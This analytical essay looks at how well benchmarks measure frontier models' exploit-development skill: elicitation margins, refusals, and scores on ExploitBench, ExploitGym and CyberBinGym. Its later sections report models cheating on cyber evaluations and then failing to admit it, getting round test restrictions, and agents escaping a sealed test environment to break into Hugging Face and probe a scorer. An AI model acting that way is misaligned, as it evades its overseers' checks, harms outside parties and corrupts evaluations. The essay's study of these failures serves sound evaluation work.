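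The two large gains show how much an unchanged model's measured skill can rise. But in each case a single team produced both scores, so the gains don't show how long users would have taken to find the same improvements. Both tests also used high-school puzzles. Opus 4.8's score hardly moved when nobody changed the setup, which suggests that time alone adds little. Scores can also fall, as they did for the GPT-5.6 models on the defensive benchmark BOTS v1.

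Counts of real flaws are also hard to interpret. Epoch AI looked at 21 organisations, some of which had received Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. These organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% more in May. Epoch AI warns that spending on the search also rose sharply, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic, and that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. AISLE, a startup, claims that some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. If earlier models could have found many of these flaws, part of the rise came from higher spending, and tests may have underestimated how well those models could find bugs.

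### When the model changes but the name does not

The clearest rise in AISI's results came from a new version of a model. In its first evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, as The Decoder reported in April 2026. A newer checkpoint that AISI received later completed it in 6 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

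The checkpoints had only ten attempts each, so luck could explain part of the difference. If they were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of their nine combined successes on The Last Ones about 18% of the time, and all three on Cooling Tower about 11% of the time. Both would happen only about one time in 50, so the newer checkpoint probably was better.

Epoch AI calls the two versions "early" and "April". Partners in Project Glasswing received the April version on 7 April, but some published tests, including AISI's first evaluation, had used the early one. On Epoch AI's index, the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

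The early version was very close to GPT-5.5, so some observers concluded that Mythos Preview was no great advance. Epoch AI points out that they weren't necessarily wrong, because they were talking about a different version. Several benchmarks in the first comparisons also hid the April version's lead because models were already close to the highest possible score. Newer tests such as ExploitGym still had room to show it.

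The success rate doubled between AISI's two results, but the first evaluation had tested a weaker model than the one Anthropic's partners received. Plotting both results under one name could lead readers to credit better elicitation for the increase. A margin for better prompts and tools isn't meant to cover a difference between models. Testers can avoid the confusion by naming the checkpoint beside each score and retesting the version that the developer releases.

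### What margins do safety frameworks require?

Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, which means applying safeguards before a model reaches the level the developer considers dangerous. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and a threshold as reached if the model passed half of the tasks. A model could therefore reach the threshold with an average success rate of 5%, if it succeeded 10% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest.

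By July 2026 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer worked this way. Its four thresholds cover existing chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. None covers hacking or includes a numerical allowance for later gains. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead.

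OpenAI defines levels for cyber risk. When it assessed gpt-oss, it fine-tuned the model before release to estimate later gains by measurement, instead of adding a margin for them.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another developer's promise to test more often, or change its alert threshold, if its "safety buffer is no longer adequate". The review gave that framework 25% for its account of later enhancements and called for details of which ones the developer had considered and what it had forecast. It also notes that buffers matter more for reasoning models, because users can often raise these models' performance by paying for more computing.

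Developers can follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may also show this in other ways. The *Overview* also gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission's enforcement was due to begin. Companies that sign the code must reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if they have reason to believe that a model's abilities have changed materially or are likely to. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at set points, which they can define by time, by the computing power available to users, or in other ways.

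According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code also requires up-to-date elicitation methods that match what likely misusers could do. In an example framework based on the code, METR (2025) includes "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't say how large they should be. These rules cover model evaluations in general and don't set a separate margin for exploit development or any other hacking skill.

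Courts could eventually demand more. Wei and colleagues note that American liability law may require developers to consider foreseeable modifications to their models.

### Adding one margin to two skills

A general margin can badly misjudge individual skills because it ignores how much room for improvement is left. Suppose a new model scores 10% on exploit development and 92% on triggering known bugs, and the two tests have the ceilings Epoch AI uses for ExploitGym and CyberGym. The ExploitGym ceiling is 65%, because Wang and colleagues estimated that 60% to 70% of the flaws allow a full exploit. The CyberGym ceiling is 95%, because about one in 20 descriptions is too vague to identify the flaw. The first score could then rise by at most 55 points and the second by at most 3.

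The simplest margin is METR's 8 points. Adding them raises exploit development to 18% and triggering known bugs to 100%, but the second figure is above the ceiling.

A margin that multiplies the odds avoids this. The odds are the score divided by the part of the test the model could still gain, so a score *s* on a test with ceiling *c* has odds *o* = *s* ÷ (*c* − *s*). If the margin multiplies the odds by *m*, the new score is

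*c* × *mo* ÷ (1 + *mo*)

METR's improvement from 30% to 38% multiplied the odds of success by about 1.4, while GPT-4o's improvement from 26 to 79 of 85 tasks on InterCode-CTF multiplied them by about 30.

| Margin | Exploit development | Triggering known bugs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 92% | 82 points |
| 8 points | 18% | 95% (capped) | 77 points |
| Odds × 1.4 | 13% | 93% | 80 points |
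| Odds × 30 | 55% | 95% | 40 points |

The choice of margin hardly matters for the nearly saturated skill, which can't rise by more than three points. For the weak skill, the model would solve about an eighth of the test with the smaller factor and more than half with the larger one. The larger factor comes from a test that started with a very poor scaffold, so a team that has already used good tools and a large budget should expect a rise closer to the smaller one. If the team used one short attempt per task, a score of 10% is a poor guide to what users will manage later.

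### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

METR's results are the best-known reason to expect small gains after release. Once OpenAI had trained GPT-4 well, METR's considerable effort to improve its performance added little, and METR tentatively concluded that dramatic gains are hard to get from a model that its developer has already trained to act as an agent. Davidson and colleagues also expect each extra enhancement on the same task to add less than the one before. Developers may be able to make some improvements only once, such as having a model answer many times and submitting its most common answer.

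One commenter on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* doubts that the makers of commercial scaffolds could raise scores on SWE-bench, a programming test, by more than the difference between Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Minimal scaffolds also seem to be enough for the strongest models in some hacking tests.

Larger budgets show the opposite pattern, as AISI finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher token limits. On The Last Ones, GPT-4o stops improving early, while Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber climb steeply after the first million tokens, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Davidson and colleagues found something similar in 2023. Larger models gained more than smaller ones from being told to reason step by step, and small models struggled to learn to use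 tools.

As models improve, the gains from elaborate scaffolds can shrink while the gains from larger token budgets grow. Elaborate scaffolds make up for poor planning and memory, so they should add less as models get better at planning and keeping track of their work. A better model can make use of more tokens because it is less likely to waste them repeating a mistake. A release test with a small token cap is therefore likely to underestimate the newest models most, at least on long tasks that they haven't nearly mastered.

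## Does weakness at binary exploitation remain when refusals are gone?

Most models remain weak at binary exploitation when refusals are gone. In a test with provider filters relaxed, models that triggered most of the bugs still exploited only a minority of them, and they refused too rarely for refusals to explain the gap. The strongest models of 2026 have closed much of this gap on bugs in one browser engine. But in a recent test on compiled programs without source code, the best agent triggered 88% of the bugs and exploited 20%.

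### From a bug to control

An attacker who knows about a memory-safety bug still needs several steps to control the program. They have to make the program run the flawed code and trigger the flaw, which usually causes a crash. A crash only proves that something in memory went wrong, so they next have to control what the program reads or overwrites. If the program has a sandbox, a barrier that keeps damage inside one part of memory, they also have to extend that control past it. Only then can they try to make the program run commands of their choosing.

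A model can get through the early stages by reading source code carefully, but the later ones depend on what happens while the program runs, such as where each piece of data sits in memory and which part of the program will use it next. Most programming languages and tools hide these details, so a model could be a very good programmer with little practice at handling them. Wang and colleagues add that an exploit usually chains many steps, so the model also has to keep track of a long plan.

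### Where models stop

*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured triggering and exploiting on the same 100 real bugs from 53 open-source projects. For each bug, the agent got two compiled versions of the program, one with the bug and one with the fix, but no source code or description of the flaw. It had to work out what the fix had changed and build an input that triggered the bug only in the old version. It also had to exploit a running copy of the old version and read a secret flag. The researchers used trusted access and read the transcripts to reject any flag obtained without a real exploit.

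| Agent | Bugs triggered | Bugs exploited | Average time per task | Average calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 in Codex | 88 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 2.1 hours | 286 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 85 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 1.3 hours | 116 |
| Kimi K3 in Kimi Code | 64 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 5.8 hours | 487 |

Opus 5 triggered nearly as many bugs as GPT-5.6 but exploited fewer than a third as many. GPT-5.6's success at exploitation also varied with the kind of bug. It triggered 37 of the 40 bugs in which a program reads or writes past the edge of a block of memory, but exploited only four of those programs. It exploited eight of the 15 programs that followed an invalid memory address.

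Scoring each task only as a success or failure doesn't show how far the failed attempts got. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) split exploitation into 16 steps and used software to check each one. It tested models on 41 bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with V8's defences left on. The model received the source code and the patch that fixed the bug. Each attempt could last up to 300 turns, and the score counted every step a model reached in any of three attempts. The table groups the 16 steps into stages and gives the number of bugs on which each model reached them.

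| Model | Flawed code | Trigger | Control inside the sandbox | Control beyond the sandbox | Running its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
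| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every model reached the flawed code on nearly every bug, which is easy when the patch shows where it is. The weaker models struggled to get beyond a crash. Four stronger ones gained control inside the sandbox on 10 to 16 bugs but almost never escaped it. GPT-5.5 escaped on two bugs, and on one of them it was one step short of running its own code.

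Lee and Brumley describe Mythos Preview as having no such boundary, but they base this on the 21 bugs where it escaped the sandbox. It gained control inside the sandbox on 35 bugs and escaped on 60% of them, so the sandbox was an obstacle for Mythos Preview too, though a much smaller one. On one bug, it carried out a plan that Lee had once discussed with another expert and dropped as too complex.

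GPT-5.5 reached full control with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold, but sources differ on how often. Lee and Brumley's preprint reports one bug. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic post published a week later, reports two for the only model besides Mythos Preview to reach full control. Bugcrowd, where Brumley works, also reports two, but adds that GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox about half the time, which doesn't fit the preprint. Bugcrowd may be describing an earlier stage, since GPT-5.5 with Codex CLI gained control *inside* the sandbox on 20 of the 41 bugs.

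### Harder targets and software defences

ExploitGym starts at a later stage, because the model receives an input that already triggers the bug. The model also gets the source code and a target it can reset and attack again. The table shows Wang and colleagues' results from two-hour runs with the software defences off. Percentages are shares of the tasks in each group.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | Chrome's JavaScript engine (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All (898) |
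|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 (20.6%) | 38 (20.5%) | 12 (6.2%) | 157 (17.5%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 (13.7%) | 27 (14.6%) | 22 (11.4%) | 120 (13.4%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 (7.3%) | 15 (8.1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 54 (6.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 (2.3%) | 2 (1.1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 15 (1.7%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 (1.9%) | 2 (1.1%) | 0 | 12 (1.3%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 (0.8%) | 3 (1.6%) | 0 | 7 (0.8%) |
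| GLM-5.1 | 4 (0.8%) | 0 | 0 | 4 (0.4%) |

The three best models solved the same share of ordinary-program tasks as browser-engine tasks, although Wang and colleagues call the browser engine substantially harder. The counts are lower for the browser engine partly because the benchmark has nearly three times as many ordinary programs. The large drop in scores is on the kernel. Wang and colleagues point out that other processes disturb the kernel's memory, many of its bugs depend on timing the attacker can't fully control, and a crash leaves little information behind.

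GPT-5.5 coped with the kernel much better than the others. It solved 22 kernel tasks to Mythos Preview's 12, although it solved far fewer in the other two groups. A single score for "binary exploitation" would hide that difference. The comparison between these two models isn't perfectly even, because Anthropic ran Mythos Preview itself and gave it an extra file of instructions. (Cheng and colleagues write that all the models had identical prompts, which contradicts the paper.)

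Wang and colleagues then reran the solved tasks with standard software defences turned on. Successes fell from 157 to 45 for Mythos Preview, from 120 to 21 for GPT-5.5 and from 54 to 3 for GPT-5.4. The other four models solved none. The browser engine's defences stopped GPT-5.5 on 24 of 27 tasks but Mythos Preview on only 21 of 38.

Some of those losses would probably have occurred with the defences off, because agents don't repeat their successes reliably. In one CyberBinGym experiment, GPT-5.6 made three attempts at each of 20 tasks and exploited five of them at least once. Its success rates imply that only seven of the 15 attempts at those five tasks worked. When Wijayadi and colleagues ran a similar test of defences on the 20 bugs that GPT-5.6 had exploited in the main experiment, two exploits still worked. Chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop, but the defences may be somewhat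 less effective than the raw numbers suggest.

### Could refusals account for the failures?

Some of these failures could still be learned refusals. But even if GPT-5.4 had solved all 36 ExploitGym tasks that Wang and colleagues saw it refuse, its total would have been 90 (10.0%), well short of GPT-5.5's 120. These refusals therefore can't fully explain even the gap between two successive OpenAI models.

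Hidden refusals are harder to rule out, but there would have to be many of them to explain GPT-5.4's score. If 60% of the bugs are exploitable, which is the low end of the estimate for this benchmark, that makes 539 tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 54, so refusals alone could explain the result only if it refused the other 485, about 13 times as many as Wang and colleagues counted. It also worked on the average task for 104 minutes and made 444 calls, the most of any agent, which would be unusual for a model that refused more than half its tasks.

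CyberBinGym allows the same check with triggering as the reference skill. If refusals alone separated the two scores, GPT-5.6 would have refused to exploit

1 − 20/88 = 77%

of the bugs it could trigger. The figure for Opus 5 is 93%, and for Kimi K3 it is 100%. Wijayadi and colleagues give no refusal count to compare with these rates. But every agent had accepted an instruction to attack the program, and most runs produced a working trigger. Kimi K3 spent an average of almost six hours on each task without a single success, so unwillingness is a poor explanation for its zero.

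The case is less clear for Opus 5, which made the fewest calls. A model that held back only at the last stage would produce the same totals, and Anthropic's public filters for Opus 5 block that stage. Trusted access should have removed those filters, but not any similar reluctance in the model itself.

ExploitBench has the weakest protection against refusals, because the eight public models ran through their companies' general interfaces. Lee and Brumley mention no relaxed filters. They scanned transcripts for obvious refusals and describe none, but the scan covered only 615 of the 1,107 runs without coaching. GPT-5.5's spending is better evidence that filters didn't block it at the start, because its runs cost $51 on average and a run blocked that early costs almost nothing. It isn't clear why GPT-5.5 could work so freely here, since OpenAI's default filters had stopped it on every ExploitGym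 task.

### Does more time or help close the gap?

Extra time helps the strongest models much more than the weaker ones. Wang and colleagues gave two models six hours per ExploitGym task instead of two. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 15 tasks in the first 30 minutes and almost nothing after that. Mythos Preview kept solving tasks well past the two-hour mark and hadn't levelled off by the end. Its score of 157 therefore understates what it can do, while Opus 4.6's score of 15 seems close to its limit, at least in that scaffold.

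Nobody ran GPT-5.5 for six hours, although it hit the two-hour limit on 36% of tasks. Even if it had solved all of those tasks with more time, it would have reached only about 49%, which is below the low estimate of what is possible, so the time limit alone can't explain everything it missed.

Wijayadi and colleagues varied several kinds of help for GPT-5.6 on 20 CyberBinGym tasks. The results pull the two skills apart.

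| What changed | Triggered | Exploited | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, then maximum reasoning | 30% to 90% | 0% to 25% | 30 to 65 |
| Buggy version only, then both versions | 55% to 90% | 10% to 25% | 45 to 65 |
| One attempt, then three | 68% to 90% | 12% to 25% | 57 to 65 |

Each kind of help raised both the trigger rate and the exploit rate. The gap between them widened in percentage points, because more of the remaining triggering tasks were easy, but the exploit rate rose more in proportion. Going from one attempt to three roughly doubled the exploit rate and raised the trigger rate by about a third. Better elicitation therefore makes the lag look larger here as a difference and smaller as a ratio. With only 20 tasks, each task is worth five percentage points, so the direction of these changes matters more than their exact size.

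Telling the models what the bug was made no clear difference, so finding it evidently wasn't the main problem. On 50 tasks, GPT-5.6 exploited 12 without a description of the bug and 10 with one, while Kimi K3 went from none to one.

Giving agents more information at the start may help more. CyberBinGym and ExploitGym share 41 bugs. In ExploitGym, where agents had the source code, a description and a working trigger, they captured the flag on 18 of them. In CyberBinGym, where agents had only compiled programs, they exploited nine, all among those 18. The two studies used different agents and environments, and some ExploitGym flags came from a different bug than the intended one, so the extra information may not account for the whole difference.

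Encouraging models to keep working had mixed results. Lee and Brumley repeated their tests with automatic messages that urged a model to continue if it stopped early, submit what it had if it seemed stuck, and finish up when turns were running out. With these messages, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 bugs, up from 13, but escaped it on only one, down from two. Gemini 3.1 Pro got worse at every stage, partly because connection failures ended about three times as many of its runs. Mythos Preview took full control of 16 bugs, down from 18. It exploited 21 across both sets of runs, so even the best model missed bugs that it could exploit on another try.

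Lee and Brumley argue that a limited budget doesn't explain the public models' trouble at the sandbox, since failed runs ended at widely different points and didn't cluster at 300 turns. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a model may have ended a run early by giving up. And 300 turns isn't many, since Mythos Preview needed 206 on average to get beyond the sandbox when it succeeded. Its attempts also cost $204, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5's, so an equal number of turns didn't mean an equal amount of computing. The coaching results support Lee and Brumley better than the pattern of endings does.

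### When a model gives up early

Of the two models that often judged ExploitGym bugs unexploitable and stopped, Claude Opus 4.7 gave up much faster. It averaged 14 minutes and 54 calls per task, compared with 67 minutes and 286 calls for the older Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 76 minutes, so it either stopped less often or took longer to decide.

The verdict may sometimes have been right, because some of the bugs probably are unexploitable. When it was wrong, the model may not have seen a way forward, or its developer may have trained it to stop once further work looked pointless, which saves customers money (Opus 4.7 cost $3.40 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $21.76). The model may also have been refusing without saying so.

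ExploitBench offers some evidence on Opus 4.7 because its instructions told every model not to give up, and the coaching then reinforced this. With coaching, Opus 4.7's spending per attempt rose from $30 to $46. It still gained control inside the sandbox on 12 bugs, and it gained control beyond the sandbox on one bug instead of none. If stopping early had been hiding a lot of skill, the extra work should have uncovered more of it. This doesn't rule out a disguised refusal, because a model with a real aversion to the task could continue when told to without making a real effort.

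Whatever the cause, stopping early probably didn't lower Opus 4.7's score much. Opus 4.6 worked nearly five times as long per task and solved only eight more tasks, a difference of less than one percentage point. If Opus 4.7 was the better hacker, it could have gained more than that by working longer, but its ExploitBench results give little sign of much untapped ability.

Models also misjudge bugs when they show no sign of reluctance. On one CyberBinGym bug, Opus 5 triggered the flaw and concluded that it allowed reading memory but not changing it. GPT-5.6 started from the same kind of crash, changed its input and took control of the program. On two other bugs, GPT-5.6 stopped at a crash, while Opus 5 went on to a full exploit. Both models seem to be unreliable at judging what a bug allows, which is a weakness in the skill itself. I think this is the simplest explanation for most early stops,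 though the published evidence can't settle the question for Opus 4.7.

### How many of the bugs can anyone exploit?

Impossible tasks lower a model's score on a benchmark. An estimated 60% to 70% of ExploitGym's tasks, or 539 to 629, are exploitable. Mythos Preview solved 157, which is 25% to 29% of those. All the models together, including the six-hour runs, solved 239, or 38% to 44%. Allowing for impossible tasks shrinks the lag but leaves most of it.

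CyberBinGym doesn't estimate how many of its 100 bugs can be exploited. Agents exploited 22 of them, so at least those are possible. On these 22, Opus 5 got no further than a crash on 13 and Kimi K3 on 17, so both models have a real weakness at binary exploitation.

The 22 tasks are much weaker evidence about GPT-5.6, because its own successes put 20 of them on the list. If no other bug in the set is exploitable, GPT-5.6 solved 91% of the possible tasks and hardly lags at all, but if all 100 are, it solved 20%. The overlap with ExploitGym narrows this range a little, because agents there captured the flag on nine shared bugs that nobody exploited in CyberBinGym. If those programs are equally vulnerable in both benchmarks, at least 31 of the 100 are exploitable, and GPT-5.6 solved at most 65% of them. It triggered 88% of the full set, where every bug has a known trigger, so some lag remains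 even if only those 31 are exploitable.

The choice of bugs can also change a score a lot. With defences on, Mythos Preview took full control on 18 of ExploitBench's 41 V8 bugs (44%), while 17 of its exploits worked on ExploitGym's 185 V8 bugs (9%). ExploitBench draws on a public tracker of V8 exploits, supplies the patch and pools three attempts. Many of ExploitGym's V8 bugs come from automated testing, which finds many crashes that can't be exploited, and the models did better on bugs that people had reported.

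### Has the lag narrowed in newer models?

The weakness has shrunk quickly on ExploitBench. According to Cheng and colleagues, the strongest models of February 2026 could barely develop exploits in simulations with most defences off. In June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third as many output tokens. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed a score of 100%. Penligent, a security company that repeats OpenAI's figures on its blog, gives 78.5% for Sol. LLM Stats' score-tracking page, *ExploitBench*, gives 78% for Claude Fable 5, which was presumably run without its cyber filters because they would have blocked the test.

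These percentages are shares of steps completed, not of bugs exploited, and each bug has up to 16 steps. A model that gained control inside the sandbox on every bug but never escaped it would complete nine of the 16, or 56%. A model that escaped every time but never took over the program would complete 14, or 87.5%. We therefore can't tell from Sol's 78.5% how many bugs it fully exploited. Astra scored 100%, so it completed every step and fully exploited every bug.

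If Astra's score is sound, the 20 bugs that Mythos Preview never fully exploited were exploitable, and Mythos Preview failed on them through lack of skill or bad luck. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* lists reasons for caution. OpenAI ran Astra without its production safeguards and pooled five attempts per bug, while Lee and Brumley pooled three. OpenAI also warns that Astra may have seen some of these old bugs before, and in one task Astra failed to exploit the bug it had been assigned.

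Models are further from a perfect score on other tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) on FrontierCyber, a suite built on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). FrontierCyber covers more than binary exploitation, so not all of the unsolved challenges are evidence of weakness in that skill.

OpenAI also reports that the GPT-5.6 models improve on ExploitGym with more reasoning. It ran those tests over a faster connection than its customers get, so the models could do more work before the time limit than they could in an outsider's run. In OpenAI's tests on Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and built parts of an exploit but never produced a complete working attack by itself.

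None of these sources gives an exploitation score for Claude Opus 5.5 or Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Opus 5.5 has a CyberBench score, but that benchmark includes no exploit writing.

Whether GPT-5.6 looks weak at binary exploitation depends heavily on the test. Sol completed 78.5% of the steps on ExploitBench, where it had source code and a patch, and several attempts were pooled. On CyberBinGym, where it had compiled programs and one attempt, GPT-5.6 exploited 20% of the bugs. Astra has no room left to improve on ExploitBench, so that benchmark can no longer measure whether it lags. CyberBinGym could measure this, but Wijayadi and colleagues didn't test Astra.

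## Which errors make hacking skill look greater than it is?

Refusals and weak elicitation lower a score, but other errors raise it. A model may cheat, reach the goal by a route the testers didn't intend, or remember the answer from its training data. If invalid successes like these add *u* to a score, the test shows *a* − *d* + *u*, and the formula for measured lag gains a third part:

measured lag = (*a*ᵣ − *a*ᵢ) + (*d*ᵢ − *d*ᵣ) + (*u*ᵣ − *u*ᵢ)

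Invalid successes on exploit tasks hide a real lag in hacking skill, but on the programming tests used for comparison they make the lag look larger than it is.

### Cheating

AISI defines cheating as reaching a task's goal by a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) describes how often models cheated in its cyber tests. AISI ran five models 475 times each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*. All five tried to cheat, though AISI never prompted them to.

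The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 attempted a shortcut in 14.1% of its runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The OpenAI models mostly attacked systems outside the task and searched the internet for solutions, while the Claude models more often got around the test environment's restrictions.

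To find these attempts, AISI had another AI model read the record of each run. The researchers adjusted this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked how many cases it missed from a set people had found by hand. The monitor can still miss cases, so the rates are lower bounds. Asking the models could not replace the monitor, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also of little help, since Opus 4.7 wrote none for 87% of its cheating actions.

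The rates count attempts to cheat, so they don't mean that GPT-5.4's published score is 14 points too high. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a score, and it knows of no successful cheating in the results it has reported. A tester who checked only the flags couldn't rule out successful cheating.

AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and it thinks training methods matter more. The task probably matters too. When AISI misconfigured one test so that it couldn't be solved, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems. If models cheat mostly when they are stuck, cheating will raise scores most on the skills where they are weakest, but this is a guess because AISI doesn't break down cheating rates by skill.

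Testers who catch a model cheating still have to decide how to score the run, and that choice can matter even more than it does for refusals. METR (2026) faced this choice when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on programming tasks, where Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. R&D World reports how METR's estimate of the length of task Sol completes half the time changed with how those runs were scored.

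| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Using the last one as the programming reference would make Sol's hacking skill look much further behind than using the first.

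### Flags won through a different bug

In ExploitGym, agents often captured the flag through a bug other than the intended one, which doesn't count as a success.

| Model | Flags captured | Valid successes | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
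| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

The scoring rule changes the apparent rate of progress. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the number of flags more than tripled, but valid successes only a little more than doubled.

Wang and colleagues read the transcripts and found that agents had usually noticed a more useful flaw near the intended one and switched to it. Less often, an agent decided that the intended bug was unexploitable and searched the program for another. Wang and colleagues regard this as an important sign of ability, since nobody had told the agents about these flaws. The number of flags is the better measure for a company that wants to know whether an agent could take over its software, while the number of valid successes is better for judging how dangerous a particular bug is.

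Counting only valid successes may also understate skill at exploiting a given bug, because an agent that finds an easier way in stops working on the intended one. Without the other flaws, GPT-5.5 might have solved some of those 90 tasks as intended. Its score on the intended bugs could then have been anywhere from 13.4% to about 23.4%, probably nearer the bottom if it had given up on many of those bugs before exploiting another flaw.

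The AI judges that decided which successes were valid made few mistakes. Wang and colleagues compared two of them with human labels on 58 exploits. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed every time. The Claude Opus 4.6 judge agreed 56 times and wrongly accepted two of the 28 invalid exploits, both of which targeted an unrelated bug. Normally both judges scored every flag and people settled disagreements, but only the Claude judge scored Mythos Preview's flags. If it accepted invalid exploits at the same rate there, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be invalid, too few to erase its lead over GPT-5.5.

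In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on ExploitGym with reduced refusals and no production filters escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) first reported that the agents were looking for the test's solutions, but a later investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The break-in took real hacking skill, but it also shows that a correct flag and a supposedly sealed test environment aren't enough to make a score trustworthy.

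### Flags won without an attack

Some CTFs let agents get the flag without an attack. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* traced 1,056 flags that six models had recovered back through the transcripts. For 72.9% of the flags, the paper found an attack that the agent had carried out. For another 10.9%, the agent had worked out the flag by reasoning, and people confirmed the derivation. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. In 151 of these cases, the agent could read the flag without attacking anything, and in 17 it remembered or looked up the answer.

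Security researchers who rechecked a sample of those labels agreed with 86.7% of the verdicts that no attack had taken place, so some of the 151 may be real solves.

Counting only flags with an observed attack behind them lowered each model's score by 17 to 23 percentage points. The share of flags without an observed attack was 8.6% on CTFTiny and 31.0% on Cybench. Faulty test environments may explain some of the Cybench figure. In one run, a Claude Opus 4.8 agent couldn't reach the target, found the organisers' solution online and copied the flag from it. The typical model in this study recovered only 36% of the Cybench flags, far fewer than the strongest models in Kassianik and colleagues' runs, so the 31.0% shouldn't be used to correct those scores.

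An easy puzzle can also overstate a model's skill because solving it takes little of that skill. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on reverse-engineering challenges from picoCTF and the harder NYU-CTF. Only 6% of the successful picoCTF runs got as far as taking the compiled program apart, compared with 64% on NYU-CTF. Many of the picoCTF challenges supply source code, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can reverse-engineer a program without it.

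### Remembered answers

To check for memorised answers, Kassianik and colleagues ran a control on the defensive benchmark BOTS v1 in which models had no tools and no access to the attack records they would need to work out the answers. Splunk, a company that makes log-search software, published the questions and records in 2017, so both may be in the models' training data. The middle column gives scores from a version that also supplied official answers to earlier questions in the same investigation.

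| Model | Normal test | No tools, with earlier answers | No tools, question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 62.1% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 77.2% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 74.8% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 39.3% | 18.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 19.9% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 18.9% | 13.1% |

Three models earned about half the points without seeing any evidence. The normal test also supplied earlier answers for 23 of its 31 questions, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. Tools and records added only 14 points to Sol's score but 65 to Luna's. Sol's eight-point lead over Luna on the normal test is weak evidence that Sol is the better investigator.

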